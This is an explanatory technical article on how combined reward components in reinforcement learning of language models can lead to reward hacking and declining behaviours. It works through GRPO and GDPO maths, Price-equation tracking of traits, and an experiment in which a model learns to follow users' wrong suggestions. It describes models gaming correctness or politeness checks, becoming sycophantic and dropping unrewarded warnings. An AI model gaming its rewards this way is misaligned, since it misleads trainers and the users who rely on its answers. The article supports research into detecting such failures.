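# Detecting reward hacking and declining behaviours in reinforcement learning with several reward components

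## How several rewards become one number, and three ways a behaviour can get worse

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to language models after the models have learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing and, usually, to imitate good answers. They want the model to do several things at once. A model that answers customers' questions for a shop, for example, should get the facts right, keep its replies short, stay polite, and not give away other customers' details. Trainers commonly write a separate score for each quality they can measure, add the scores together, and train the model to increase the sum. The sum can go up while one of the qualities gets worse. Sometimes trainers would accept that trade if they saw it, but in other cases training has damaged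 the model and they can't tell from the sum alone.

### Prompts, rollouts and scores

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the basic training loop. Trainers give the model a prompt, ask it to write responses, rate them, and update the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, because it amounts to a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. One response is called a *rollout*. If the model takes several steps to complete a task, such as searching a database, reading the result and then answering, the rollout is the whole episode.

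A *reward component* is one of the separate scores that a rollout receives. Some components come from simple programs. OpenAI's *Graders*, the manual for a set of scoring tools that the company is phasing out, lists a string check that returns 1 or 0, similarity measures that give partial credit, and arbitrary Python code. It also lists "score model" graders, in which a second language model reads the response and written instructions, then returns a number. Those instructions are often a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and trainers can make each item a separate component.

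Rewards can also come from a learned reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers collect human preferences between pairs of responses, train a model to predict them, and use its output to score responses that no person has read. Penalties are the simplest kind of component, such as a deduction for every tool call or for every word past a limit. A preference for short answers can also be expressed as a bonus. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a brevity reward that is 1 for a response under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0 otherwise.

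### Adding the components up

The update needs a single number per rollout. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum,

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + … + wK rK,

where r1 to rK are the K component scores, w1 to wK are fixed weights, and R is the *aggregate reward*. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call this weighting common practice. The training objective, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) sets it out, is the expected value of R: its average over the training prompts and over the rollouts that the policy would generate for them. So there are two layers of averaging. A policy can raise the objective while getting worse on some prompts, and it can raise the objective while getting worse on some components.

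OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for outside developers, gives an example of combining two rewards into one. The model answers questions about a company's security policy with a verdict and an explanation. A string check marks the verdict, a second language model grades the explanation between 0 and 1, and the formula is "0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation". A response with the right verdict and a worthless explanation gets 0.5, the same as a response with the wrong verdict and a perfect explanation. The combined score therefore can't distinguish between two very different failures.

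The weights determine how much a gain in one behaviour counts against a loss in another. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that trainers tune them by hand and that the components may push the policy in conflicting directions. The total reward can rise even when some components stay flat or fall.

### From the total to an update

A total of 0.6 means little on its own. It might be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Training methods therefore convert it into an *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout scored than the ones it competes with. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second large model to predict the score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which generates a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with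 one another. The DeepSeekMath team used 64 per question. For rollout i the advantage is

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage is entirely relative. A mediocre response gets a positive advantage if the responses it is compared with are worse.

The trainers of an online shop's support assistant might reward correctness with weight 0.5, politeness with 0.2 and brevity with 0.3. A customer asks when a refund will arrive, and the policy generates four replies.

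| Reply | Correctness | Politeness | Brevity | Aggregate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right date, warm, long | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.68 | +0.47 |
| B: right date, curt, short | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | +1.25 |
| C: wrong date, warm, short | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| D: wrong date, fairly polite, long | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.14 | −1.47 |

The group's mean is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.28. Reply B is the rudest of the four and has by far the largest advantage. In basic GRPO, every token in a rollout shares the rollout's advantage, so the update makes all of reply B more likely, both the correct date and the curt phrasing. One step does little harm, but whether politeness falls over a whole run depends on how the components vary together across many rollouts, and on whether the trainers normalise the total, as here, or each component separately.

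GRPO limits the policy update in two ways. It clips the objective, which removes any gain from changing a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one step, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a reference model. Both restrain change in general, regardless of which behaviour the policy is losing.

The loop then starts again with new prompts. From time to time the trainers save a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, which they can later compare with others, continue training from or release. According to its guide, OpenAI's fine-tuning service creates a checkpoint at every validation step (a periodic test on prompts outside the training set) and keeps the three with the highest average reward on those prompts. When the reward has several components, this selects checkpoints by their combined score, so an earlier checkpoint that was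 much more polite but had a slightly lower total would be discarded.

### What counts as reward hacking

The best-known early case involved a single reward. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and never completing the race, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

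*Reward hacking* means gaining measured reward while the outcome the trainer wanted gets worse. To make this precise, theorists distinguish the proxy, which is the reward that training uses, from the true reward, which would score what the trainer actually wants and which the trainer can seldom write down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J1(π) for the average score of policy π under one reward and J2(π) for its average score under another. The two rewards form a *hackable* pair if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

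J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

In words, the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2), so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so a proxy can leave out a room the owner values without being hackable.

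That reassurance depends on the robot having only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every randomised policy is available, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same score. Language models are randomised policies, so practically any reward a trainer could write for one is hackable in this sense. But this definition only requires that a bad pair of policies exists, and a given training run may never get near it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower test, under which hacking occurs when the true reward falls below that of a chosen base policy. This is closer to what a trainer wants to know, which is whether the model has got worse.

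When a reward has several components, the proxy is their aggregate. Li and colleagues define *multi-reward hacking* as the case where the policy that maximises the aggregate is worse, by the true reward, than some other policy with a lower aggregate. They describe this as a property of the aggregate, not of any one component. It can occur even when each component is a good measure of what it stands for, so checking every component for loopholes does not rule it out.

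### Three kinds of decline

"The model got worse although the reward went up" can describe quite different situations, and evidence that would reveal one may be useless for another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, similarly argues that the term "reward hacking" covers distinct mechanisms, which researchers should not pool into one rate. For a model with several rewards, it helps to ask where the decline shows up. The support assistant, with invented figures, can illustrate all the possibilities.

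In a **traded-off decline**, a component's own score falls while the aggregate rises. Suppose the assistant starts with average scores of 0.80 for correctness, 0.70 for politeness and 0.40 for brevity, which give an aggregate of 0.66. Later the averages are 0.74, 0.72 and 0.75, and the aggregate is 0.74. The replies have become shorter partly by leaving out the second of two steps that a customer needs to follow. All the measures are working properly, and the correctness check has marked those replies down. Whether this is also reward hacking depends on what the shop wanted. If its customers abandon long replies, losing six points of correctness might be acceptable, and the weights were suitable. But if a wrong refund date harms the shop far more than a long message does, the weights were wrong. A record of each component's average during training can reveal this kind of decline, because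 the component's own score falls.

A component is **gamed** when its score rises while the behaviour it stands for gets worse. Say the correctness check returns 1 whenever the reply contains the right refund date (the string checks in OpenAI's manual include an operation that works like this). A reply that mentions three possible dates will pass more often than a reply that commits to one, so training makes such replies common. The correctness score rises, but customers know less than before. Similarly, if the grading model gives high marks for thanks and apologies, the assistant may open every reply with both and then fail to address the complaint. Wang and colleagues list "politeness inflation" among the surface features that policies exploit. A chart of the components will show only an improvement. Disagreement between the component's score and a *held-out measure* of the same behaviour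 could reveal the problem. A held-out measure is a test or grader whose scores the trainers never use as reward.

In an **unscored decline**, the behaviour that gets worse has no reward component. For example, before training, the assistant used to warn customers that closing an account also deletes their purchase history. The warning adds nothing to the correctness score, because the check looks only for the closing procedure, and it can push a reply over the length limit. Replies without the warning therefore score slightly higher on average, and after enough updates the warning disappears. All three component scores may have risen in the meantime because the replies really are correct, polite and brief.

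*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general form of this problem, in which a reward covers only some of the attributes a person cares about. It derives conditions under which optimising such a reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Skalse and colleagues summarise these conditions as decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost, meaning that each further gain on a rewarded attribute is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of the other attributes. Real training runs stop long before this limit, so the theorem indicates the direction of the risk but does not predict how far utility will fall in a given run. People can detect a decline in an unscored behaviour only by reading the replies and noticing what is missing, or by using a test built for that behaviour.

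*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an older classification, which divides faulty rewards by the designer's mistake: wrong weights on the right concerns, the wrong measure for a concern, or a measure that covers only part of the relevant domain. These categories match the three declines only loosely. For example, a reward that ignores one concern entirely counts as a "wrong measure" in that classification, while the loss it leads to would be an unscored decline.

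One run can contain all three kinds, and which kind a given loss belongs to depends on what the trainers score. If the shop adds a fourth component for warnings and they still disappear, the chart would show a traded-off decline. The assistant might instead attach a warning to every reply, relevant or not, until customers stop reading them, and the new component would then be gamed.

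## Why the total can rise while one behaviour declines

In the earlier example of four replies about a refund, one update made the curt reply more likely. Whether politeness keeps falling depends mainly on the covariance between the politeness score and the aggregate reward. Covariance is positive when two scores tend to be above their averages in the same responses, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. A score's variance is its covariance with itself, which measures how much the score differs between responses and is never negative.

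### The change in each component

Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of every response to a prompt by exp(η × R), where R is the response's aggregate reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Among all updates that move the policy equally far from its current state, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), this one raises the average reward the most. Real training only approximates this update, because a neural network can't adjust the probability of each response separately, but the general pattern is similar. For reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives "replicator-like dynamics", in which responses with an above-average advantage gain probability and the rest lose it.

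When η is small, exp(η × R) is close to 1 + η × R. After rescaling, the probability of each response has changed by a factor of about

1 + η × (R − mean of R).

Averaging the score r_k of component k over the new probabilities, and subtracting its old average, gives

change in the mean of r_k ≈ η × Cov(r_k, R).

The same calculation with R in place of r_k gives

change in the mean of R ≈ η × Var(R).

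So the average total rises unless every response has the same total, and this holds whatever happens to any single component. Because R is a weighted sum, the covariance for component k splits into parts:

Cov(r_k, R) = w_k × Var(r_k) + the sum, over every other component j, of w_j × Cov(r_k, r_j).

The term w_k × Var(r_k) comes from component k's own reward and always raises its score. The remaining terms come from the other components, multiplied by their weights, and can raise or lower it. Component k's score falls when these remaining terms together lower it by more than w_k × Var(r_k).

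For the four refund replies, politeness has a weight of 0.2 and a variance of 0.0275, so its own reward contributes +0.0055. Its covariance with both correctness and brevity is −0.025. Correctness has a weight of 0.5 and so contributes −0.0125, while brevity has a weight of 0.3 and contributes −0.0075. The sum is −0.0145, so politeness would fall, more because of correctness than brevity. Four replies are far too few to show how the whole policy behaves, but trainers could do the same calculation over thousands of rollouts.

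The weighted changes of all the components have to add up to η × Var(R), so with positive weights they can't all fall in the same small step. If one component drops, one or more others must rise by enough to offset it.

With many prompts, the relevant covariance is the one within each prompt, because training changes the policy's responses but not the prompts. Suppose easy questions get short, correct answers and hard questions get long, wrong ones. Brevity and correctness are then positively correlated across all rollouts. But if longer answers to any one question are more often correct, a reward for brevity will push correctness down. The same analysis applies to GRPO's advantages with a small change. Subtracting the group's mean has no effect apart from rescaling, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each prompt a different step size. The rule for combining components can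 also change their effective weights.

### A worked example

Take a single prompt, and score each response 1 or 0 for correctness and 1 or 0 for brevity. At the start the policy produces four types of response:

| Type of response | Share | Total, equal weights | Total, brevity weighted 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| Correct and short | 10% | 2 | 3 |
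| Wrong and long | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Correctness averages 0.6 and brevity 0.4. Each score is either 0 or 1, so its variance is p × (1 − p), where p is its average. This gives 0.24 for both. Both scores equal 1 in only 10% of responses. If they were independent, it would be 24% (0.6 × 0.4), so their covariance is 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14.

With equal weights of 1, correctness and brevity each have a covariance with the total of 0.24 − 0.14 = +0.10. A step size of 0.1 therefore raises each by about 0.010, although the two conflict.

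Now give brevity a weight of 2:

- Correctness: 0.24 − 2 × 0.14 = −0.04, a change of −0.004 per step.
- Brevity: 2 × 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.34, a change of +0.034.
- Total: 0.24 + 4 × 0.24 − 4 × 0.14 = 0.64, a change of +0.064.

With a brevity weight of 2, the total reward changes by −0.004 + 2 × 0.034 = 0.064. Applying the exponential update exactly, without the small-step approximation, gives changes of −0.0042 in correctness, +0.0345 in brevity and +0.0648 in the total. Correctness rises at first if the brevity weight is below 0.24/0.14, or about 1.7, and falls if the weight is above that.

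For a component that is simply pass or fail there is a more intuitive way to write the covariance:

Cov(r_k, R) = p × (1 − p) × (average total of passing responses − average total of failing responses).

In the example, correct responses have an average total of 1.33 and wrong ones 1.50. Correctness falls because wrong responses, on average, earn more.

The factor p × (1 − p) also affects how early anyone could notice a decline, because it is small when nearly every reply passes. Suppose 99% of replies pass a safety check, every passing reply earns a total of 1.0, and every failing reply earns 1.5 because it does better on everything else. At a step size of 0.1, the pass rate takes about 48 steps to drop from 99% to 90%, but only about 44 more to drop to 50%. The reward gap is 0.5 throughout, but the decline starts slowly because there are very few failing replies for the update to reinforce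 at first.

### The same weights over many steps

The covariances change as the shares of the response types change, so a negative covariance at the start doesn't determine where the run ends. The table below shows the results of applying the exact update repeatedly, with brevity still weighted 2 and a step size of 0.1. The middle columns start from the four types above. The last two columns start from a policy whose responses are 60% correct and long, 30% wrong and short, and 10% wrong and long, with none both correct and short.

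| Step | Correctness, four types | Total, four types | Correctness, no correct and short type | Total, no correct and short type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 1.81 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 2.14 | 0.39 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 2.60 | 0.21 | 1.78 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

With all four types available, correctness dips by two points, returns to its starting level at about step 11 and then keeps climbing. Wrong and short responses spread first because there are many of them and they have a higher total than correct and long ones. Correct and short responses have the highest total, and once there are enough of them, they displace all the others. In the run without correct and short responses, the available response with the highest total is wrong and short, so correctness falls and doesn't recover. The total rises at every step in both runs.

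The recovery could take much longer if good responses are rare. Suppose 0.1% of responses are correct and short at the start, 60% are correct and long, 30% are wrong and short, and 9.9% are wrong and long. Correctness then falls to about 14% near step 32 and returns to 60% only around step 61. This estimate is optimistic because the calculation updates every possible response, while GRPO learns only from the responses it samples. With groups of eight, fewer than one group in a hundred would contain a correct and short response at the start. A trainer might stop the run, or a limit on how far the policy may move might keep it from changing enough, long before such responses became dominant. A temporary dip and a permanent loss can therefore look alike early on, and to tell them apart the trainer would need to know whether the policy ever produces responses that do well on both components.

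### Behaviours that nobody rewards

The derivation also applies to scores that are not part of the reward. If s scores any property of a response, such as whether it includes the shop assistant's warning about deleted purchase history, the average of s changes by about η × Cov(s, R). A rewarded component has its own variance term pushing its average up, but an unrewarded behaviour has no such term, so any negative covariance with the total is enough to lower its average.

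Suppose half of the shop assistant's replies about closing accounts include the warning. Of the replies with the warning, 30% meet the length limit, compared with 60% of those without it, and the two groups do equally well on correctness and politeness. The covariance between the warning and brevity is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.075. Brevity has a weight of 0.3 in the total, so the warning's covariance with the total is −0.0225, and warnings become rarer. A reward component for the warning would add 0.25 times its weight to this covariance, so any weight above 0.09 would make warnings more common at first. That weight is quite small, but trainers would add the component only if they had thought of the warning.

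The same formula applies to a gamed component. Its score has a positive covariance with the total, so it rises, while the quality it is meant to measure has a negative covariance and falls. This is possible because the score is an imperfect measure of the quality.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this on an exact footing with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a biological trait changes between generations. They define the weight ω of a response as its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The mean of ω over the old policy's responses is 1. If s is the old trait score of a response and Δs is the change in that score when the model is updated, then

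change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + mean of (ω × Δs).

The covariance is the *selection* term, the change in the average that occurs because training makes some responses more common. The other part, the *transmission* term, comes from changes in the score of the same response. Transmission is zero for properties of the text, such as rudeness, because a rude reply is equally rude whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can be non-zero for properties of the network's internal activity, which may differ between checkpoints even when the text is the same. Replacing the grader between two checkpoints would also make it non-zero.

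The equation holds for an update of any size, and the reward does not appear in it. For a small exponential update, ω is about 1 + η × (R − mean of R), and the selection term becomes the η × Cov(s, R) given earlier.

Training can make a trait more or less common even when the reward doesn't target it, a process Soubki and colleagues call *trait hitchhiking*. A trait can spread without helping to earn the reward, as long as it is more common in responses that earn it. They compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness from 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

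### Testing the equation on toy policies and language models

Soubki and colleagues began with a policy small enough that they could calculate everything exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs had a hidden quality, drawn at random, which set its chance of earning a reward of 1. Some pairs also had a trait. The reward did not depend on the trait, but the researchers could make it more common among high-quality actions, more common among low-quality ones, or unrelated to quality. They then ran 2,000 GRPO updates, with 64 prompts per update and eight sampled actions per prompt.

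The trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative, even though the reward was the same in every condition. The Price equation is true by algebra, so its match to the curves is not evidence for it. The experiment is informative because it shows how far an unrewarded trait can move just through its association with quality. The estimate's accumulated error at the end of training was at most 0.0052 with at least 64 samples per update, but reached 0.0244 with fewer.

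Their language-model experiment tested whether the estimate still works when nobody can list every possible response. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B", which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer agreed with the user. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight responses per question.

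The trait was sycophancy, defined narrowly as following a wrong suggestion. To measure it, the team wrote 512 further questions and presented each with two different wrong suggestions. They calculated how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong option. The difference is 0 if the suggestion has no effect and 1 if the model always copies it. This avoids counting a model as sycophantic merely because it is bad at arithmetic or always picks the same letter.

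Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When suggestions were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, the effect was near zero at the end. In every condition, the accumulated Price estimate, averaged over the three runs, ended within 0.033 of the directly measured change.

The covariance relation gives a plausible reason for the dividing line. If a model can't do the arithmetic and picks each of the four options equally often, choosing the suggestion has a covariance with the reward of 3/16 when the suggestion is correct and −1/16 when it is wrong. If suggestions are correct with probability q, the average is (4q − 1)/16, which is zero at 25%, positive at 50% and slightly negative at 10%. The real model wasn't necessarily guessing at random, and this calculation covers only the first step.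 But it fits the observed split and doesn't require any fault in the reward, because copying was a good way to be correct on the training prompts.

The hint experiment differs slightly from the example of the foxes' ears, which had no part in making the animals tame. Copying a suggestion produced correct answers, so it helped earn the reward as well as being associated with it. The danger for a trainer is still similar, because the correctness score can improve throughout training while the model loses its ability to resist a mistaken user. The trainer would notice the loss only on prompts with wrong suggestions.

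It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to large models. The experiments limited answers to 16 tokens, updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and left out GRPO's clipping and its penalty for moving away from a reference model.

A further experiment used a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, and responses of up to 256 tokens to grade-school maths problems. The traits were internal features that the team extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate directions. They tracked 15 of the 32,768 features: five that initially correlated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with almost no correlation with correctness. Over 20 updates, the first group generally rose and the second generally fell. The Price estimate had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change at each update. However, the researchers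 made the transmission term zero by training only layers after the one where they read the features. Ordinary training also changes the earlier layers, and the experiment doesn't show how closely the estimate would match the measured change in that case.

### Which pressure caused the change

A Price estimate uses ω, which reflects everything that changed a response's probability. The estimate therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from that of a penalty on movement, or the effects of different reward components from each other. If sycophancy grew during a run with six components, the estimate would show how much it grew but not which component was responsible.

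In the idealised setting, the covariance of a trait with R is the weighted sum of its covariances with the components, so it can be split by component. For the account-closing warning, the whole −0.0225 came from brevity. Trainers could calculate this breakdown from rollouts during a run, but it would be only a guide because real updates don't follow the exponential rule exactly.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team reports having verified it empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines. The aim is to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that trainers can change the cause instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.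 This is more ambitious than the Price estimate, which accounts for a change between two checkpoints without attributing it to a part of the training.

Apollo Research argues that discussion of how traits spread currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would let researchers test them. One of these arguments is the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In this model, training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected, but the outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was to begin with. The worked example shows both effects. Responses that were both correct and short had the highest total reward and took over, but how soon they did so depended on how common they were at the start.

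### Where the relation stops being useful

The covariance describes the policy at one moment. In the four-type example, the covariance between correctness and the total was negative at step 0 but positive by step 7. The internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base mostly levelled off after three to five updates, while correctness on the training batches kept improving. Each feature's initial correlation with reward indicated which way it would change, but not by how much or for how long. Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting, not forecasting. It needs the policy from both before and after an update, so a trainer can't use it to predict the update's effects.

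Predicting the change from rewards alone is also difficult because a neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses. An update on refund questions can therefore shorten the assistant's answers about product safety, even if the batch contained no product-safety questions. The exponential rule doesn't account for this spillover, but the Price estimate does if the trainers calculate ω on the kind of prompts affected.

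Both calculations need a score, s, for the behaviour. If nobody at the shop has thought about the warning, there is no s to put into the formula. For internal traits, training may also change how the network represents a concept, and a fixed score then gradually stops measuring it. Soubki and colleagues suggest checking or refitting such scores during training. They froze the relevant layers, but concede that this may be impractical elsewhere.

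Long responses make the Price estimate in particular less precise. The weight ω of a response is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so small changes multiply. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. For 16-token answers, a sample of 1,024 responses is then about as informative as 1,017 equally weighted ones. This falls to roughly 690 at 1,000 tokens and 19 at 10,000 tokens, because a few responses with enormous weights dominate the average. Real tokens aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but long reasoning and multi-step tasks easily reach such lengths. For these, it is usually better to sample new responses from both checkpoints and compare the average trait scores directly. That comparison doesn't use ω, so its precision depends on the number of responses and how much their scores vary.

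## How the rule for combining rewards decides which one loses

The covariance calculation assumed that each component influences the policy with exactly the weight the trainers gave it. But training methods convert reward totals into advantages before they update the model, and this can change how much each component counts. Two teams with the same components and weights may damage different behaviours because one adds the scores before normalising them and the other adds them afterwards.

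### What adding and dividing throw away

GRPO adds up each rollout's component rewards, then subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The total does not show which components a rollout passed, as in OpenAI's example of a verdict and its explanation. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this *profile aliasing* in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*.

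Dividing loses something else. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail components, so that each total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They are exactly the same if the totals are 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. Passing both tests when the other rollout passes neither therefore counts for no more than passing one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in the refund example.)

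Their alternative, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), normalises each component within the group and only then adds:

A_k(i) = (r_k(i) − group mean of r_k) / group standard deviation of r_k

A(i) = w1 A1(i) + w2 A2(i) + … + wK AK(i)

Totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, twice those for totals of 0 and 1. A last step then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so they don't grow with the number of components.

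GDPO doesn't remove aliasing altogether. Three rollouts that score (1, 1, 0) on one component and (0, 0, 1) on the other have equal totals, and with equal weights GDPO gives them all zero advantage, because their normalised scores, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel. Liu and colleagues use this example but claim that the advantages are non-zero. Li and colleagues prove that the same cancellation occurs whenever every rollout in a group passes exactly one of two tests.

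GDPO changes the effective weights. Dividing component k by its own standard deviation is equivalent to dividing its weight w_k by that standard deviation, separately for each prompt. In the refund example, correctness and brevity each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and politeness has one of 0.17. The nominal weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for correctness, politeness and brevity become 1.0, 1.2 and 0.6, so a point of politeness now counts for more than a point of correctness.

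| Reply | Advantage, sum normalised | Advantage, each component normalised |
|---|---|---|
| A: right date, warm, long | +0.47 | +0.72 |
| B: right date, curt, short | +1.25 | +0.94 |
| C: wrong date, warm, short | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| D: wrong date, fairly polite, long | −1.47 | −1.62 |

Normalising rescales the last column to the same overall spread as the other. The curt reply still scores highest, and politeness would still fall, but only about a quarter as fast.

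### Large rewards and tiny rewards

GRPO's denominator is the standard deviation of the total reward. The variance of that total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its components, so a component with a wide numerical range can determine most of it. *CorrGRPO* gives an example with four rollouts and three rewards. Two of the rewards are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and the third, on a much larger scale, is nearly unrelated to either. The third reward's variance alone makes up 91.1% of the total variance. That reward therefore almost entirely determines how strongly the model learns from this prompt, and the close agreement between the other two has little effect.

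The paper's method replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which don't depend on scale, and leaves the numerator unchanged. All rollouts for a prompt share the denominator, so the change scales the whole group's update without changing which rollout ranks highest. An appendix proves this for the reward part of the update. The method changes only the balance between prompts, so a reward with a huge range will still dominate the ranking unless the trainers rescale it.

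That balance can matter, at least in the paper's experiments. On a test of 228 programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved 15.8% after GRPO, 16.2% after GDPO and 24.1% after CorrGRPO. Another experiment rewarded agents for completing the user's task and for resisting malicious instructions planted in tool outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised task completion without an attack from 38% to 90% in the training environment. On a separate benchmark, Agent Security Bench, task completion without an attack fell from 65% to 30% after GRPO and to 60% after CorrGRPO. Both runs used equal weights.

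Dividing by the standard deviation can also inflate the effect of a reward that looks negligible. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a hard maths problem, all of them wrong, and one of them is brief. If brevity has a weight of 0.01, the brief attempt scores 0.01 and the other seven score 0. The mean is 0.00125, the standard deviation is 0.0033, and the brief attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. It would get the same advantage with a brevity weight of 1, because the weight cancels. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, about two thirds of groups contain no correct answer, and in all of those the brevity reward determines the entire update. A trainer looking at average rewards would see brevity contributing at most 0.01.

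### Why the more reliable reward wins

Li and colleagues built a small model to find out where such pressures lead. It has a *primary* reward, such as correctness, and an *auxiliary* reward, such as brevity, each either 0 or 1. For one prompt, the policy chooses among three actions. One earns nothing. The other two have these outcomes:

| Outcome | Auxiliary-favouring action | Primary-favouring action |
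|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η | η |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The *compatibility* η is the chance that a response satisfies both rewards at once. The *primary success rate* ρ is the chance that an attempt at the primary task succeeds, given that the response doesn't satisfy both. Because that attempt can fail, the primary-favouring action sometimes earns no reward, while the auxiliary-favouring action always earns at least one. For example, if the primary reward is for correct answers to maths problems and the auxiliary reward is for short ones, a model can always keep its answer short but will sometimes get the maths wrong.

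Let f(P, A) be the rule that combines the two scores. A *symmetric* rule treats the components alike, so f(1, 0) = f(0, 1). The plain sum is one example. Both actions earn f(1, 1) with probability η, so that part cancels when their averages are compared. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary-favouring action always gets the value of a single success, and the primary-favouring action gets it only with probability ρ. The difference in average reward is therefore

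(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)).

This difference is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the auxiliary-favouring action averages 1.10 and the primary-favouring one averages 1.01, so the difference is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09.

Suppose the trainers actually value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. The auxiliary-favouring action is correct 10% of the time and always brief, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The primary-favouring action is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.829. Training selects the auxiliary-favouring action because its training reward is 0.09 higher, even though its true reward is 0.639 lower. In general, if the true weights are wP and wA, the sum selects the worse action whenever ρ × wP is greater than wA.

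By the theorem, GRPO ends up choosing the auxiliary-favouring action with probability approaching 1, whatever the starting policy. The proof uses the fact that a rollout's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the more reliable action has the higher average advantage at every mixture of the three actions. Early training can be misleading, though. In a calculation starting from 50% useless actions, 5% auxiliary-favouring and 45% primary-favouring, the primary-favouring action gains at first because it is far better than the useless one, and the true reward rises too. The auxiliary-favouring action takes over later, reaching 99% after about 10,000 steps.

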